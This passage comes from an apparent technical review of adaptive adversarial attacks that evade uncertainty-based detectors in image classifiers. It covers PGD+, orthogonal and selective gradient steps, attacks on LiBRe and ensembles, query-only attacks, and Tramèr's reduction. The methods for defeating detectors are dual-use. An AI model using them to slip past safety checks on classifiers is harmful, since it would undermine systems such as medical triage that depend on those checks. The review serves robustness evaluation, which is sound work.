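| Function-space variational | 38.79% → 17.52% | 30.94% → 24.17% | 20.82% → 20.09% |

PGD+ was stronger than plain PGD in nine of the eleven comparisons. Its advantage was largest on MNIST, where some detectors still worked reasonably well against plain PGD. On CIFAR-10 it had little room to improve, because plain PGD had already made the networks more certain about attacked images than about clean ones.

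The HMC network on MNIST still did better than random rejection under PGD+, possibly because the attack's second stage ignores the label. An image that has only just crossed the decision boundary can then move back into the correct class, where uncertainty is also low. Feng and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

They also adapted PGD+ to the cats-and-dogs network from Smith and Gal's study, where the gradients shrank during a 40-step attack. The first stage attacked the network with dropout switched off, and the second lowered the uncertainty with dropout on. The attack cut accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

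### Steps that leave the other aim alone

In the selective version of Bryniarski and colleagues' attack, each step optimizes the classifier's loss if the image does not yet have a label the attacker wants, and lowers the detector's score if it does. If lowering the score pushes the image back across the decision boundary, the next step returns to the loss, a safeguard that PGD+ lacks.

But a step that helps one aim can undo progress on the other. The orthogonal version removes the part of each step that would do so. When the attack is working on the loss, it moves along

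$$d = \nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla U}{\lVert \nabla U \rVert_2^2}\, \nabla U$$

For example, suppose an image has two pixel values, with a loss gradient of (3, 1) and an uncertainty gradient of (1, 2). Following the loss gradient would also raise uncertainty. The formula gives (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1), and a short step in that direction still raises the loss but leaves uncertainty unchanged. The original paper and *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which restates the method, swap the two gradients in the projection. In the usual notation, their formula would only rescale the loss gradient, but Bryniarski and colleagues' explanation makes the intention clear.

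Combining this idea with FGSM or MIM takes care. In the example, taking the sign of (2, −1) gives (1, −1), which is no longer orthogonal to the uncertainty gradient. The new direction happens to lower uncertainty here, but in other cases it could raise it. MIM also adds up gradients from earlier steps, each adjusted for the image as it was at that step.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested their attacks on four detectors that had survived earlier evaluations. The table shows the share of images that the classifier assigned to a randomly chosen wrong class and the detector missed, at a false positive rate of 5%. The perturbation budget was 0.01 or 0.031 (about 8/255) in the L-infinity norm.

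| What the detector looks for | Original evaluation, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns planted to lure attackers | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Unusual activity in late layers | At most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 100% |
| Disagreement with a second network | At most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 100% |
| Unnatural relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | Not run | 100% |

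None of these detectors uses Bayesian uncertainty, so the results are evidence that the attack works but not direct evidence against the detectors examined here. They do show how misleading a weak adaptive test can be. Neither version of the attack always performs better, and Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly to new defences.

### One step and many steps against LiBRe

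Deng and colleagues tested their own detector, LiBRe, against adaptive attacks by adding an uncertainty term to each attack's objective. They used the same ImageNet network as in their main test. The table compares the AUROCs for these adaptive attacks with those for the ordinary attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary | With uncertainty term |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.000 | 0.9996 |
| FGSM, L2 | 0.995 | 0.9627 |
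| DIM | 1.000 | 0.9998 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.984 | 0.2374 |
| PGD | 0.994 | 0.2211 |
| MIM | 0.996 | 0.1627 |
| Carlini–Wagner loss | 0.985 | 0.0363 |

If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate would detect only about one MIM image in a thousand, given MIM's AUROC of 0.1627.

FGSM hardly benefits from the extra term because it measures both gradients only once, at the original image. The classifier is usually confident and correct there, so raising the loss tends to raise uncertainty too, and a single step has to trade one aim off against the other. An iterative attack can measure the gradients again after the label has changed, when moving deeper into the wrong class both raises the loss and lowers uncertainty. LiBRe's training on noisy images also helps against FGSM, which cannot keep adjusting its pattern until the copies of the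 last block agree.

However, the number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because DIM takes as many steps as MIM and gains nothing. DIM computes its gradients on transformed copies of the image, so it may be lowering the uncertainty of those copies rather than of the image the detector receives. Computing the uncertainty term on the untransformed image would test this.

The very low score for the Carlini–Wagner loss fits Bryniarski and colleagues' argument. In Deng and colleagues' definition, this loss becomes zero once the classifier predicts a wrong class, so from then on the attack optimizes only for lower uncertainty. The other attacks keep raising the cross-entropy even after the label is wrong.

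Deng and colleagues don't report *λ* or the share of images that still fooled the classifier. If the attack put too much weight on uncertainty, it could have produced a low AUROC while leaving many images correctly labelled and therefore harmless. The undetected success rate would show whether this happened. Deng and colleagues accept that attackers with full access would probably defeat LiBRe, but argue that it remains strong against attackers who don't know how it works. That condition is fragile because the method is published.

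They suggest adversarial training as a remedy. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* describes training a detector this way as a contest in which the attacker changes images to raise the detector's loss and the defender adjusts the detector's weights to lower it. The trained detector would still need testing against attacks it wasn't trained on.

### Making a classifier certain without changing its label

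An attacker can do harm without changing the classifier's prediction. If a doctor uses uncertainty to decide which tumour outlines to check, an attacker can make the system look certain about an outline it already gets wrong. Ledda and colleagues studied attacks that lower uncertainty whether or not the prediction is correct. The altered images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, but they undermine the same uncertainty score that a detector uses.

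One of Ledda and colleagues' attacks directly minimises the variance of the sampled predictions. Another, the stabilising attack, pushes the averaged prediction towards the class that already scores highest, so it never has to cross a decision boundary. It lowered both variance and entropy more than the direct attack did. They ran the attacks for 150 steps on CIFAR-10 networks. At a budget of 8/255, the variance fell to about one ten-thousandth for networks trained with dropout and about one millionth for an ensemble of five. The ensemble was therefore the easiest to manipulate, although ensembles usually give better uncertainty estimates on ordinary data. A larger ensemble might resist more.

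They then mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never learned, and attacked only the unfamiliar images. With a large enough budget, the networks began rejecting the familiar images first. Feng and colleagues found the same weakness with images from other datasets.

In 2021 Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv went further with an attack that, as Feng and colleagues describe it, raises the uncertainty of correctly classified images and lowers that of misclassified ones. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and rejects the ten it is least sure about. With ideal uncertainty scores, it rejects all ten errors and gets the other 90 right. After a fully successful attack, it rejects ten correct answers and gets 80 of the remaining 90 right, or 89%. The attack doesn't change accuracy on the full set, so monitoring that accuracy wouldn't reveal it. Unlike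 the stabilising attack, it requires the attacker to know the true labels.

### Defences that seemed to hold

Malinin and Gales give the most direct evidence that some uncertainty scores are hard to evade. They used MIM to run an attack that tries to swap the probabilities of the two leading classes. If a network predicts 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the attacker aims for 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02, which would change the label but not the entropy. For a Prior Network, the attacker tries to swap the two classes' Dirichlet parameters, which would leave the mutual information unchanged too.

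On CIFAR-10, the attack reached the target class almost every time against an ordinary network. It succeeded on about 45% of images against the standard Prior Network and 40% against the version trained on FGSM images, after many more steps. The AUROC for both fell by only about ten percentage points. Attacks computed on a network trained from a different random start failed altogether.

There is good reason to doubt that the attack was strong enough. The budget was 40, apparently in levels out of 255, which is five times what RobustBench allows. A network trained only against FGSM is unlikely to resist most attacks of that size, so the optimisation probably got stuck. The attack also had to reproduce a whole target distribution, although an attacker needs only a wrong label with an uncertainty score below the threshold. Images that ended up in a class other than the true or target one counted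 as failures. Malinin and Gales call for tests with stronger attacks, and PGD+ or selective steps would be natural choices. The failed transfers add little evidence of robustness, because the attack performed poorly even on the network it was optimised against.

The minimum-uncertainty detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues chooses new sampling probabilities for every image, which in principle need not make it much harder to attack. When the probabilities minimise the uncertainty, a small change in them has almost no effect on it, so the attacker can treat them as fixed for one step and recalculate them for the next. The detector's layer-by-layer approximations make this less exact. If adding an uncertainty term lowers an attack's success rate, the detector may impose a trade-off between fooling the classifier and lowering its uncertainty, or the attacker may have chosen a poor *λ*. Telling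 these explanations apart requires trying several values of *λ* and a staged attack.

USAD tests whole batches rather than single images, so a serious adaptive attack would have to optimise the images together to match the feature spread of a clean batch.

Yun and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 33.70% under their adaptive attack, at a 5% false positive rate, so about two-thirds of the images fooled the classifier and escaped detection. A better attack could raise that share.

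### Attackers who can only send queries

An attacker without the weights can't compute the gradient of the uncertainty, but a visible refusal provides some of the same information. A label-only attacker can count an attempt as successful only if the system returns a wrong label, and treat refusals as failures. HopSkipJump then needs a starting image that the system accepts under a wrong label, such as an ordinary photograph from another class. From there, its binary search finds the edge of the region where the system accepts a wrong label, instead of the boundary between classes. If the original lies 3 units from the class boundary and the detector refuses everything within 1 unit of it, the closest useful image is 4 units away. Evading the detector requires a larger change to the image and more queries.

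If the system returns probabilities, a score-based attacker can calculate the entropy and include it in the objective. If the system instead refuses uncertain images without returning scores, the attacker can't tell which of the refused images are better partway through the search. A search that changes large blocks of pixels might skip past the refused images, or the attacker could start from an image already beyond them. If the system flags images without telling the attacker, the attacker can only aim for high confidence, which may not be enough to avoid detection.

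There is little direct evidence on attacks that lower uncertainty without using the model's gradients. Deng and colleagues tested SPSA but didn't use it to lower uncertainty, and Ledda and colleagues left attacks without access to the model for future work. The closest experiment is a transfer attack by Carlini and Wagner. They trained two dropout networks on different parts of MNIST, computed evasive images on one and tried them on the other. The attack succeeded 90% of the time, and 98% when they allowed the average change to the images to be 15% larger. This shows that an attacker doesn't need the detector's exact weights, but the experiment didn't measure how many queries an attacker would need to evade the detector without a substitute network.

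### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Feng and colleagues cite *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (2022), in which Florian Tramèr showed how to turn a robust detector into a robust classifier. This result casts doubt on the idea that detecting attacks is easier than classifying attacked images correctly, even though a detector may refuse to answer.

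Suppose a system accepts a clean image *x* and labels it correctly, and refuses every image within *ε* of *x* that it would mislabel. Now let an attacker change *x* by at most *ε*/2. A new classifier can handle the altered image as follows:

1. Search all the images within *ε*/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts.
2. Return the label of that accepted image.

The search always finds an image, because *x* itself is within *ε*/2 of the altered image and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is also within *ε*/2 of the altered image, so it is at most *ε* from *x*, and its label is correct by assumption. The new classifier is therefore correct on every image altered by at most *ε*/2, half the original budget.

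A claim about detection implies a claim about classification. If a detector for CIFAR-10 protected 90% of images at 16/255, counting false alarms on clean images as failures, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would have to exist. The best model on RobustBench reaches 75.28%. Such a detector would therefore imply a large advance on a problem researchers have struggled with for years. Feng and colleagues argue that strong detection claims deserve the same scrutiny as claims of robust classification.

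Nobody can run the first step efficiently, because it requires searching an enormous number of possible images, and an ordinary gradient search may miss the accepted ones. The result therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector that outperforms every practical classifier.
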